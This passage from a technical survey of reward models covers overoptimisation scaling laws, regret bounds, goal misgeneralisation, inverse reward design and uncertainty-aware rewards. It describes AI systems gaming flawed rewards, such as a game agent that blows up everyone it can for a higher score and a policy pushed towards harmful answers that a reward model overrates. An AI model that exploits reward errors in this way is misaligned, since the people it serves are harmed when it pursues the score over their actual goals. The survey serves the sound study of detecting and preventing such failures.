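The detector treats a high $E$, which means that both scores are low, as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. Given a random familiar input and a random translated one, it gave the translated one the higher $E$ 73% of the time when the answers were translated, 63% when the prompts were, and 77% when both were, compared with 50% for guessing. The method has a weak foundation because $E$ depends on the arbitrary constant that Bradley–Terry fitting leaves in each prompt's scores. Two low scores may also mean that the answers are familiar but bad.

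Some developers do without a separate reward model. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, and the trained policy $\pi$ then implies a reward for each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$,

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared this implicit reward with ordinary reward models built from the same language models. On new examples from the training dataset, the ordinary reward model was more accurate in 52% of experiments, so the two were about equal. On other datasets it won more than 90% of the time. Lin and colleagues report a mean drop in accuracy of 3% for the implicit reward under distribution shift, and a maximum of 7%.

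The difference also affected training. After one round of DPO, a small model's answers beat GPT-4's 10.1% of the time. Two more rounds, in which a reward model chose between newly written answers, raised this to 13.9% with the ordinary reward model but only 11.1% with the implicit one.

### What newer benchmarks measure

By 2025 the best reward models chose the right answer in at least 95% of the pairs in RewardBench, a widely used test. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaced its prompts with new ones written by people, and models scored about 20 points lower on average. The new test has 1,865 cases, and most have one good answer and three bad ones instead of a pair (*Beyond Rubrics*, 2026). If a model had an independent 90% chance of ranking the good answer above each bad one, it would rank the good answer first in only 73% of these cases, so part of the drop may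 come from the new format rather than from unfamiliar prompts.

A fixed benchmark covers few of the situations a model will meet. In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) search a large pool of unlabelled prompts for the answers on which two reward models disagree most, and collect judgements only on those. This saves labels, because cases where both models agree can't show which is better. But the method can't reveal mistakes that the two models share.

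Learned reward models seem to do worse on new tasks than on new wording or new policies. *Divergent Paths* (2026) trained a model to predict from the record of an AI agent's actions whether the agent would succeed. The model's chance of ranking a success above a failure was about 0.86 for agents in the training data. For agents absent from the training data, it was 0.795 when the data came from one agent and 0.835 when they came from two. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the trained model did no better than an untrained one, however many benchmarks the training data included.

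Reward models in robotics show a similar pattern. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) reports that rewording the instructions lowered its reward model's pairwise accuracy by only 0.002. When a model trained on opening a drawer was used to score closing one, accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.51, roughly chance. The drop came mainly from recordings of random movement, in which the true reward was nearly always zero. Within individual recordings, the rank correlation between predicted and true rewards fell from 0.82 to 0.47, so the predictions still tracked some progress.

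Translated prompts may have done little harm in LeVine and colleagues' test because a good summary has the same qualities in French as in English, whereas switching from opening a drawer to closing it reverses what counts as progress.

Average scores can also hide large differences between settings. In *RoboReward*'s (2026) comparison of 22 models on robot videos, GPT-5's average error was 0.811 overall but 0.310 on one subset. Training a judge in some domains also does not always improve it in others. *RM-OPD* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on a mixture of three specialist domains lowered a judge's accuracy on ordinary chat from 59.4% to 58.1%, while training a specialist for each domain and then combining them raised it to 61.0%.

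### Reliance on incidental features

A system can pass every training case by relying on a feature that accompanies the right one. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) give the standard example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. The reward was correct throughout, but getting the coin and going right had earned the same amount in training. This is an example of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

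Reward models can also fit the wrong feature. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) fitted rewards to preferences in simulated control tasks. Some rewards had very little error on test comparisons but produced poor policies. The problem worsened when the data included irrelevant features, when the stated preferences were noisy, and when the reward model received only part of the state.

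In language models, the incidental feature can be just the format of an answer. In RewardBench's mathematics questions, every correct solution had its final answer in a LaTeX box, while every incorrect one had it under a heading. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, swapped the two formats without changing the mathematics, and one reward model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%.

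The full benchmark applies 28 changes that should not alter which answer is better, including paraphrases, typing errors, extra quotation marks and renamed variables in code. All ten leading reward models tested lost accuracy, sometimes falling well below chance. Some of the changes are deliberately misleading, such as marking correct lines of code with the comment "bad", but ordinary ones also caused large drops.

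Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model with an added penalty for scoring an answer and its paraphrase differently. The table compares this model with a standard one on the original and altered questions.

| Questions | Standard, original | Standard, altered | With penalty, original | With penalty, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
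| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

Training on paraphrases also made the model more robust to other kinds of change, but lowered its accuracy on the original questions. On safety, the penalised model was less accurate on the altered questions too, although its accuracy dropped less between the original and altered versions. When Wu and colleagues used the two models to improve a language model's answers, the answers chosen with the penalised model won up to 59% of comparisons. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) reports further gains on the same benchmark, typically larger than several standard deviations across three training runs.

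### How a small average error allows a large loss

Reward models can also fail on prompts that haven't changed, because training moves the policy towards whatever scores well. Lukas Fluri and colleagues examine this in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025). They ask when a low error on the training data guarantees a good policy. Their measure of loss is *normalised regret*, which is 0 for the best possible policy and 1 for the worst:

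$$\text{Reg}(\pi)=\frac{J_{\max}-J(\pi)}{J_{\max}-J_{\min}}$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected total true reward. A training distribution $D$ is *safe* for an error $\epsilon$ and a regret $L$ if maximising any reward model with average error at most $\epsilon$ on $D$ gives a policy with regret below $L$. The error is a fraction of the range of true rewards.

Suppose users send the assistant a dangerous request. A refusal is worth 0.5 to the principal and a harmful answer 0. The starting model almost always refuses, but once in 10,000 replies it gives a harmful answer in an odd style, such as with an emoji in place of every space. The reward model scores refusals correctly but gives this odd answer a 1. Its average error on the starting model's replies is 0.0001, or 0.02% of the true range. If annotators compare random pairs of those replies, only about two pairs in 10,000 include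 the odd answer, so the comparisons would rarely reveal the mistake. Yet a policy that maximises the learned reward gives the harmful answer every time, and its regret, as a fraction of the true range, is 1.

In general, a training distribution $D$ is unsafe if some policy has regret of at least $L$ and everything it does has a combined probability below $\epsilon$ under $D$. A reward model can then give that policy's actions very high scores while barely raising its average error. If at least $1/\epsilon$ policies have regret this high and no two of them share any behaviour, no training distribution is safe, because none can give all of them enough probability. At an error of 1%, a hundred such policies would be enough.

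There is also a positive result. If $D$ gives every action in every state some probability, it is safe once the error is small enough. A sufficient condition is

$$\epsilon<\frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{J_{\max}-J_{\min}}{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}\cdot\min_{s,a}D(s,a)\cdot L$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount and $R_{\max}$ and $R_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest true rewards for a single step. The product of the factors before the minimum is at most 0.71. If the rarest action has a probability of one in 10,000 and the principal will accept a regret of 0.1, the error must be below 0.0007% of the range. Most possible answers from a language model are far rarer than that. Fluri and colleagues also show that the condition can't be loosened by more than a factor of $\sqrt2$.

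This worst-case analysis shows that a damaging reward model could fit the data, but not that training is likely to produce one. Neural networks often do better than worst-case theory suggests, and experiments are needed to measure how large the loss is in practice. Fluri and colleagues offer the analysis as one possible explanation of jailbreaks.

### Measured curves of overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the *gold* model, in place of human judges to avoid the cost of human judgements. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with it and trained smaller *proxy* reward models on those labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning or *best-of-n* selection, and tracked the policy's gold score. In best-of-n selection, the policy generates $n$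 answers and the researchers keep the one the proxy scores highest.

The gold score rose at first and then fell while the proxy score continued to rise. If $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting policy, the gold scores fitted these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the proxy. For best-of-n, the score peaks at $d=a/2b$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to data up to $n=1{,}000$ and found that it held up to $n=60{,}000$. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores. Policy size mattered little, since policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked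 at almost the same divergence.

Random error alone can't explain the fall. Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. Answers with very high scores then tend to have positive noise, so true quality rises by less than the score does. But it still rises with each extra point of score, by the variance of quality divided by the variance of the score. For true quality to fall, the reward model's errors must be different among the highest-scoring answers.

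Later studies found the same pattern without a separate reward model and with other kinds of reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits policies trained by DPO and similar methods, when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not remove the problem. Overoptimisation seems to be milder in larger models. In its review of earlier work, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports less of it at 6.9 billion parameters than at 1 billion under these methods.

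*Rubric Dropout* (2026) studied rewards based on rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for an answer. The researchers trained a policy on medical questions and tested it on a different, harder set. Its gold score there peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the proxy score rose to 72%. In a similar test on science questions, the gold score fell from 67.5% to an average of 50.4%.

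Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They treat the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$ from the starting policy, the average gain in true reward can't exceed

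$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the chance that a given answer is relevant to the current prompt. The second term comes from counting. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant, and the data reveal nothing about the rest. Even someone who knew the compared answers' exact rewards could only pick the best of about $2pM$ random draws, and the expected maximum of many normal draws grows with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

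Extra data therefore raises this second limit only slowly. With $p=1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 37%, and doubling it takes roughly the fourth power of the original number of comparisons. The formula also implies that a developer should increase the allowed divergence in line with $\log(pM)$. A smaller allowance leaves some of the information in the data unused, and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

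To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n selection reached with each amount of data $M$. For the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for $M$. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the experiment supports slow growth more firmly than the exact formula. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model and did not train a policy, so the rule may not hold for reinforcement learning.

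### Reward models that are equally accurate can train different policies

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how informative this accuracy is. They pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in their random seed, then fitted each copy to the same data five times with different seeds. They did this for three model sizes and three tasks, two in summarisation and one in dialogue.

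Within each group of 25 reward models, accuracy on data like their training data had a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. Yet two models with different pretraining seeds chose different answers from the same 16 candidates more than half the time in dialogue and in one of the summarisation tasks. Training a policy with reinforcement learning against one of the models increased the disagreement among them. The reward was *underspecified*, meaning that the training data did not determine how the models would score the answers a trained policy produced.

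If different models make different mistakes, combining their scores should help. Eisenstein and colleagues built *ensembles* of five models and used the mean score, the median, or the mean minus the standard deviation. Each prompt's scores include an arbitrary constant, and a median of scores with different constants is meaningless, so they first added a small penalty that pushes the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

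In one summarisation task, answers chosen by a single reward model beat the starting policy's answers 85.3% of the time on average. An ensemble with one pretraining seed and five fitting seeds raised this to 87.3%, and an ensemble with five pretraining seeds raised it to 90%. A larger reward model trained on the same comparisons judged the answers. A separate language model judge also favoured ensembles but detected more overoptimisation.

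Ensembles don't help with mistakes that all their members share. After training against an ensemble, about half of the policy's dialogue answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and became shorter and lost numerical detail when it was for factual accuracy. The members' scores agreed because all the members had extrapolated the same features in the same direction. Ensembles also take more compute to run. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes versions that need less, such as several scoring layers on one shared network or a single model made by averaging the parameters of several models.

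Even a clearly more accurate reward model may not produce better results when used for training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues report that RewardBench 2 scores correlate highly with later performance, so how well a score predicts training results depends on the benchmark.

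Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, compared two kinds of judge for short stories, one that reasons in writing before it chooses and one that only names the better story. At every size, the reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of human stories. But in seven of eight matched experiments, policies trained with the answer-only judges reached a higher peak Elo, a rating computed from wins and losses. The average difference was 126 points. Training a judge for longer could also make it less useful. A reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

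This result depends on the gold judge that rated the stories. That judge was itself an answer-only model, so it may share preferences with the answer-only judges. When the researchers asked a different language model to compare stories from two of the experiments, it chose the answer-only side in 42 of 80 comparisons, too few to show a clear preference. In one experiment, 94% of the answer-only policy's stories at its peak began with the same line, so a policy can evidently earn a high gold rating despite repetition that few readers would want.

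### A bound that includes the shift

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, derive a limit on how far a policy's expected learned reward $\hat r$ can differ from its expected true reward $r^*$. Apart from sampling error and an approximation in the training penalty, their limit is

$$\big|\mathbb E_{\pi}[\hat r-r^*]\big|\le C\sqrt{L_{\text{train}}},\qquad C=\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\text{train}}\left[\left(\frac{D_\pi}{D_{\text{train}}}\right)^2\right]}$$

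$L_{\text{train}}$ is the reward model's average squared error on its training distribution $D_{\text{train}}$, and $D_\pi$ is the distribution of prompts and answers under the new policy. The coefficient $C$ is 1 when the two distributions match and grows as the policy more often produces answers that were rare in the training data.

In the dangerous-request example, the squared error is 1 on one answer in 10,000, so $\sqrt{L_{\text{train}}}$ is 0.01. For a policy that always gives the odd answer, $C$ is 100 and the bound is 1. The actual difference is also 1, since the policy's learned reward is 1 and its true reward is 0. The bound therefore can't be improved without further assumptions.

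Tang and colleagues also show that $C$ is at most the product of a factor for the change in prompts and a factor for the change in the policy. If the share of easy questions falls from 80% to 20%, as in the earlier example of principal value, the prompt factor is 1.8. If users send a kind of prompt that could not have appeared in the training data, the prompt factor is infinite and there is no guarantee.

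The bound shows what makes errors grow, but it rarely gives a useful number. $C$ is at least $e^{K/2}$, where $K$ is the divergence between the two distributions. At a divergence of 10, roughly what Gao and colleagues reached with best-of-60,000, $C$ is at least 148. Rewards in this analysis lie between 0 and 1, so the bound allows any possible error unless the typical training error is below 0.007. Computing the bound also requires the true rewards, which pairwise choices don't directly provide. Tang and colleagues describe a concurrent analysis by Li and colleagues that is narrower, because it assumes a linear reward model and an exactly computed penalty.

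### When does staying close to the starting policy help?

With the usual penalty of $\beta$ times the divergence from the starting policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}$. In the dangerous-request example, the odd answer scores 0.5 higher than a refusal. The policy gives this harmful answer 1.5% of the time with $\beta=0.1$ and 69% of the time with $\beta=0.05$.

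The penalty works here only because the mistaken score is modest. If the reward model gave the odd answer a 2 instead of a 1, its average error would still be only 0.0002, but the policy with $\beta=0.1$ would give the harmful answer 99.7% of the time. Fluri and colleagues prove a general version for Bradley–Terry rewards. If every prompt has some bad answer that the starting policy writes rarely enough, a reward model can predict the comparisons almost perfectly and still produce a policy with high regret, despite the penalty. They also prove that, if the starting policy is not the best one under the penalised true reward, training will improve on it when the reward model's training error is small enough, though the required error may be impractically small.

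A fixed limit on the divergence gives firmer protection than a penalty, because no score can outweigh it. With a limit of 1 in the example, the policy can't give the harmful answer more than about 16% of the time. But the limit also restricts good answers that the starting model rarely writes, and it can lead to a bad choice among the remaining answers, as in Gölz and colleagues' example with X, Y and Z.

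In experiments, the benefit of a divergence penalty depends on how far training would otherwise go. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty worked like stopping early, because the gold score at any given divergence was the same with or without it, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings. Raychev and colleagues varied $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.002 with an answer-only judge, and the weakest penalty gave the highest peak gold rating, 1,122 compared with 357 for the strongest. The recorded divergence stayed below 0.9, so these policies had probably not yet begun to overoptimise. With a reasoning judge and $\beta=0.02$, however, one policy's rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501. The same penalty can therefore be too strong with one judge and too weak with another, and a developer has to check the trained policy's answers to find out which.

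Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, which may already be some distance from the reward model's training data if the annotators compared answers from other models. The penalty also doesn't affect which prompts users send. If the assistant learned from school questions and specialists begin to use it, the reward model may score even the starting policy's answers inaccurately.

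## Can a system tell when its reward no longer applies?

If a system could detect that it had left the conditions its reward was fitted to, it could avoid the doubtful options or ask someone, even with the reward unchanged.

### A written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass where possible. She expects only lawns and dirt paths, so her reward has no penalty for lava. A robot that optimises this reward literally may drive through lava. But a reward with a lava penalty would have produced the same behaviour on the lava-free terrain she expected, so its omission isn't evidence that she considers lava safe.

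*Inverse reward design* turns this reasoning into a calculation. Suppose the reward for a path $\xi$ is a weighted sum $w\cdot\phi(\xi)$ of its features, such as the number of steps on each terrain. Alice writes weights $\tilde w$ with a training environment $\tilde M$ in mind, and $\tilde\phi$ is the average of the features of the paths that the robot then takes there. If her true weights are $w$, the method assumes that she writes $\tilde w$ with probability

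$$P(\tilde w\mid w,\tilde M)=\frac{e^{\alpha\,w\cdot\tilde\phi}}{Z(w)}$$

where $Z(w)$ adds up the same exponential for every reward she could have written. She is therefore more likely to write a reward that leads to good behaviour in training, and a larger $\alpha$ means that she chooses more reliably. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate for the true weights:

$$P(w\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\propto P(w)\,\frac{e^{\alpha\,w\cdot\tilde\phi}}{Z(w)}$$

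Computing $Z(w)$ exactly would require solving a planning problem for every reward Alice might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it by sampling some of those rewards or by treating the robot's training behaviour as $\alpha$ expert demonstrations.

### A terrain that was missing from training

Suppose a step on dirt has a reward of −1. A step on grass has a reward of −1 or −4, with equal prior probability. A step on lava has a reward of −1 with probability 90% and −20 with probability 10%. On the training map, the robot can reach the target by taking two steps on grass or four on dirt. Alice writes a reward function that assigns −4 to grass and −1 to lava, so the robot takes the dirt path.

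If grass really costs 4, the dirt path costs 4 and the grass path 8, so Alice's reward was a good choice. If grass costs 1, the grass path costs only 2. With $\alpha=1$, the chance that she writes a reward leading to the dirt path is 98% in the first case and 12% in the second. The probability that grass costs 4 therefore rises from 50% to 89%.

The probability that the penalty for lava is 20 rather than 1 stays at 10%. No path on the training map crosses lava, so Alice's reward was equally likely under either penalty.

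Suppose the robot encounters a map where it can take one step on dirt and one on lava, or six on dirt. Taken literally, the written reward gives these routes total penalties of 2 and 6, so the robot crosses the lava. Averaging over the uncertainty gives 3.9 and 6, so it still crosses. To avoid the lava, the robot also needs a cautious rule for using the probabilities, such as comparing the worst cases. Those are 21 and 6, so it takes the detour.

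Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a rule of this kind. The planner draws sample weights $w_i$ from the posterior and looks for the path with the best worst case, either for the path as a whole or separately at each step:

$$\max_\xi\min_i\,w_i\cdot\phi(\xi)\qquad\text{or}\qquad\max_\xi\sum_{s\in\xi}\min_i\,w_i\cdot\phi(s)$$

The second version is more cautious because it can take the worst case from a different sample at each step. It was also more robust in the tests, probably because the planner had only a limited set of samples. In the example, the chance that no sample includes the large penalty for lava is 35% with ten samples and 0.5% with fifty.

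Hadfield-Menell (2021) explains in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* that comparing worst cases also requires a common reference point for the candidate rewards. Suppose one candidate scores action A at 0 and B at 1, while another scores them at 10 and 6. B has the better worst case. Subtracting 10 from both of the second candidate's scores changes none of its preferences, but now A has the better worst case. One solution is to give the starting state the same score under every candidate, which inclines the robot to stay put when it is very uncertain. In these experiments, giving the average behaviour in training the same score under every candidate worked better, perhaps because the new maps resembled the old ones.

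### What happened in Lavaland

The test environment, Lavaland, was a grid. Training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and lava covered 5% of the test maps. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured how often the robot's path entered lava.

In the simplest condition, the robot had an indicator for each terrain, including lava. In another, two sensors agreed about every terrain in training, but lava registered as the target on one and as grass on the other. The written reward used only one sensor. In both conditions, the robot entered lava less often when it used inverse reward design with cautious planning than when it used literal planning. In the second, the cautious robot favoured targets on which the sensors agreed, because a reward based on the other sensor would have explained Alice's choice equally well.

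Two harder conditions replaced the robot's terrain indicators with 50 numerical measurements of each square. In one, the designer fitted a linear reward directly to measurements from dirt, grass and target squares, and the cautious robot still avoided lava. In the other, a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, and every method did worse. The classifier had no label for lava and sometimes labelled it as a target.

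### When the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that the designer is nearly optimal. If Alice was careless, so that $\alpha$ should have been 0.1, the probability that the penalty for grass is 4 rises only to 57%. A robot that assumes $\alpha=1$ would then be too confident about terrain she did consider. The model also treats her mistakes as random, but people often repeat the same mistake.

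The robot must also know which situations she had in mind. Suppose it wrongly believes that she also tested her reward on the map with the lava shortcut. It then takes her low penalty for lava as deliberate, because a designer who knew that the true penalty was 20 would almost certainly have avoided a reward that led across lava. The probability it assigns to the high penalty falls from 10% to about 3 in 100 million, and it crosses the lava even under worst-case planning.

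Another assumption is that the candidate rewards include a reasonable approximation to the true one. If no candidate penalizes lava, the posterior will not assign any probability to a reward that does. The form of the candidates also matters. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if terrain were encoded by its red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of those values would represent the true reward well.

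Finally, the features have to distinguish what is new from what is familiar. In Lavaland, once the classifier mislabels a lava square as a target, the planner has no basis for treating that square as uncertain.

More evidence from the designer can relax some of these assumptions. In a later version, the designer writes a separate reward for each of several environments, and the method multiplies their likelihoods. Hadfield-Menell reports a study in which 30 people designed rewards for five grid maps, both one map at a time and with a single reward for all five. Designing the rewards separately took less time and gave lower regret on 100 new maps. Participants also rated it easier (5.49 versus 2.35 on a seven-point scale). They always did the separate version first, which may have put it at a disadvantage. A study of 60 people programming a simulated robot arm, with the order balanced, gave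 similar results. Both studies showed participants the behaviour to aim for, so we can't infer from the results how well people express their own preferences.

### Checking what earns a high score

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who works on how values generalise, built a small example of an agent that corrects its own reward estimate. In a game called Humans, people enter from the left and the player must get them off the screen on the right. One command drills through an obstacle. Another makes a person explode, which also kills anyone nearby and displays a large yellow frowning face. A yellow bar at the top grows whenever somebody is saved.

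The agent learned a reward from recordings of good play, using the frames before and after each rescue. The reward mostly detected the growing yellow bar. The frowning face covered the bar with yellow and scored even higher, so an agent trained on this reward blew up everyone it could.

To detect the error, the agent compared the high-scoring moments in its own play with those in the recordings. A classifier quickly learned to tell the two apart, but took longer to distinguish earlier levels of the game from later ones. The agent's high-scoring moments therefore differed from the recorded rescues by more than a change of level could explain. This suggested an error but didn't prove one, since a new and better way of saving people would also look different.

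The agent then fitted a second reward, adding its own suspicious moments as low-scoring examples. This reward led it to drill constantly, which is nearly the best strategy, and its high-scoring moments now resembled the recorded rescues. Planning for the worse of the two rewards also saved almost everyone. Training on an equally weighted average of the two was unstable, and giving the original reward more weight was disastrous.

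The correction improved the agent's behaviour, but the reward still responded to a growing bar when nobody was rescued. A commenter who reran the code measured that response at 0.58 before the correction and 0.60 after it. The agent's own play never contained a rescue without a growing bar, so bad examples from that play could rule out the explosions but couldn't separate rescues from the bar. Adding artificial frames, labelled as good, in which somebody was saved but the bar stayed still helped. As few as 40 were enough to make the reward respond to such rescues, and the response to the bar alone fell from 0.52 to 0.19.

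### Asking people which changes matter

Armstrong's agent had to guess whether an unfamiliar high score was a mistake, whereas Peng and colleagues' system asks the user. When a robot fails at a task, the user demonstrates the right behaviour once. The system then searches for the smallest change to the scene that would have made the old policy match the demonstration. If the robot fails to fetch a glass mug, for example, the system might find that the robot would have succeeded with a ceramic one. It shows the user this alternative and asks whether the material should matter. If the user says no, the system makes extra training examples by repeating the demonstration with other materials.

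Twenty people each judged 12 tasks in three simulated settings. After seeing the alternative, they were significantly more accurate at identifying what had changed than after watching only the failure. In a pilot study without alternatives, none of five people did better than chance.

The tasks also tested whether people would reject an alternative when the change mattered to the goal they had been given, such as going to the blue object. They did so 79% of the time. In the other 21% of cases, a robot that followed their answers would have learned to ignore a difference that mattered.

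Peng and colleagues supplied the demonstrations themselves, and the search relied on a known list of visual features and a tool for editing them. The method also starts only after a user notices a failure, which may be too late if the first failure is serious.

### Reward models that report uncertainty

For language models, recent work tries to attach an estimate of uncertainty to each score. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a cautious score for an answer whose reward $r$ is uncertain:

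$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb E\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right]$$

Here $\beta$ is the weight of the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, though they note that a developer could set the degree of caution separately. When $\beta$ is large, the cautious score approaches the mean of the possible rewards, and when it is small, the score approaches the lowest of them. If the possible rewards are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, the score is $\mu-s^2/2\beta$.

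In the previous section's example of a dangerous request, a refusal scored 0.5, a harmful answer in an odd style scored 1, and the policy trained with $\beta=0.1$ gave the harmful answer 1.5% of the time. If the reward model's estimated standard deviation is 0.4 for the harmful answer and zero for refusals, the harmful answer's cautious score is 0.2, and the policy gives it about 5 times in a million. If the estimated standard deviation for the harmful answer is only 0.1, the policy still gives it 0.9% of the time. Caution helps very little when the reward model's score is wrong but its estimated uncertainty is low. Hahami and colleagues make the related point that the cautious score is only as reliable as the uncertainty estimate used to compute it.

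Such estimates can come from an ensemble of reward models. If eight of ten models score an answer 1 and two score it 0, the exact formula with $\beta=0.1$ gives 0.16, but the normal approximation gives −0.09, lower than any of the ten scores. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the approximation as a default because a small ensemble can't reveal the shape of the distribution. With five models, even the variance estimate is typically off by about 71%.

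*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reduces an answer's influence on training when its reward score is uncertain. It shows how GRPO, which compares answers within a group, can amplify a doubtful score. In its example, a user asks for a brief tip, and the reward model gives a concise answer 8 and a wordy, repetitive one 20. The average for the group of four answers is 9, so after normalisation, training discourages the concise answer (−0.15) and strongly encourages the wordy one (+1.66).

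Their reward model predicts both a single score and an interval for each answer's reward. They use held-out examples to set the intervals' width, then give answers with wide intervals less weight in training. On three preference datasets, they report better calibration and less exploitation of the reward model's errors than with standard GRPO.

The intervals are guaranteed to contain the true reward at a chosen rate on average, such as 90%. This guarantee assumes that new answers and held-out examples are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information, as when all come from the same distribution. A distribution shift breaks the assumption. Suppose the intervals miss the true reward on 5% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones. They miss 10% of the time when 80% of questions are easy, which meets the 90% target, but 25% of the time when only 20% are easy. Training the policy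 can also break the assumption by changing the answers. And since the network learns how wide to make its intervals from familiar answers, the width on a new kind of answer is also an extrapolation.

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty and finds that none is consistently best. Performance depended most on model size and the choice of starting model. Methods that keep the underlying language model fixed did much better when that model had already been trained to score answers. Increasing model size brought diminishing gains on a measure that penalises confident mistakes, which the paper attributes to overconfidence. The paper did not test the methods in reinforcement learning, so it can't show which best protects a policy from a faulty reward.

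### Familiar inputs whose value has changed

Suppose the firm from earlier removes the reviewer who caught its assistant's wrong answers. Customers ask the same questions and the assistant gives the same answers, but a wrong answer now does more harm. A detector that receives only the questions and answers can't detect this change. Anything it computes from them has the same distribution as before, so it raises alarms no more often.

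Inverse reward design also misses changes in value that its inputs don't show. If the owner of a dirt path turns it into a flower bed that still looks like dirt to the robot's sensors, the robot drives over it with full confidence. A novelty detector makes the opposite error when an input looks new but its value is unchanged. For example, it flags a good summary that has been translated into French, and the principal doesn't need that warning.

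Detecting that a value has changed requires fresh information about outcomes or preferences. For example, the firm could ask people to judge 100 ordinary answers again. If their agreement with the reward model has fallen from 90% to 80%, the drop is more than three standard errors, which is large enough to investigate. The sample has to include answers that no detector flagged.

Telling a model about the change may not be enough either. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), researchers told language models the penalty for a wrong answer, let them abstain, and asked them to maximise their expected score. On school mathematics questions, the models did not abstain enough as the penalty rose, and their expected score quickly fell below that of a model that always abstained. This held across model sizes and families. GPT-5 mini behaved similarly in the tests by Zong and colleagues.

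### How much caution is worthwhile?

A cautious robot can miss rewards even when its uncertainty estimates are right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that avoids unfamiliar terrain will also avoid a giant pot of gold. If the new terrain in the earlier example had a 90% chance of being worth 50 points and a 10% chance of being worth -20, a robot that planned for the worst case would still take the detour.

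*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* reports that moderate rewards for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. The best amount of caution will depend on how often unfamiliar cases are harmful. Suppose 1% of questions are unfamiliar in a harmful way, and a detector catches 80% of these but also flags 10% of all the others. It then flags 10.7% of questions, which is too many for a firm whose staff can check only 10%, and only about one flag in 13 is justified.

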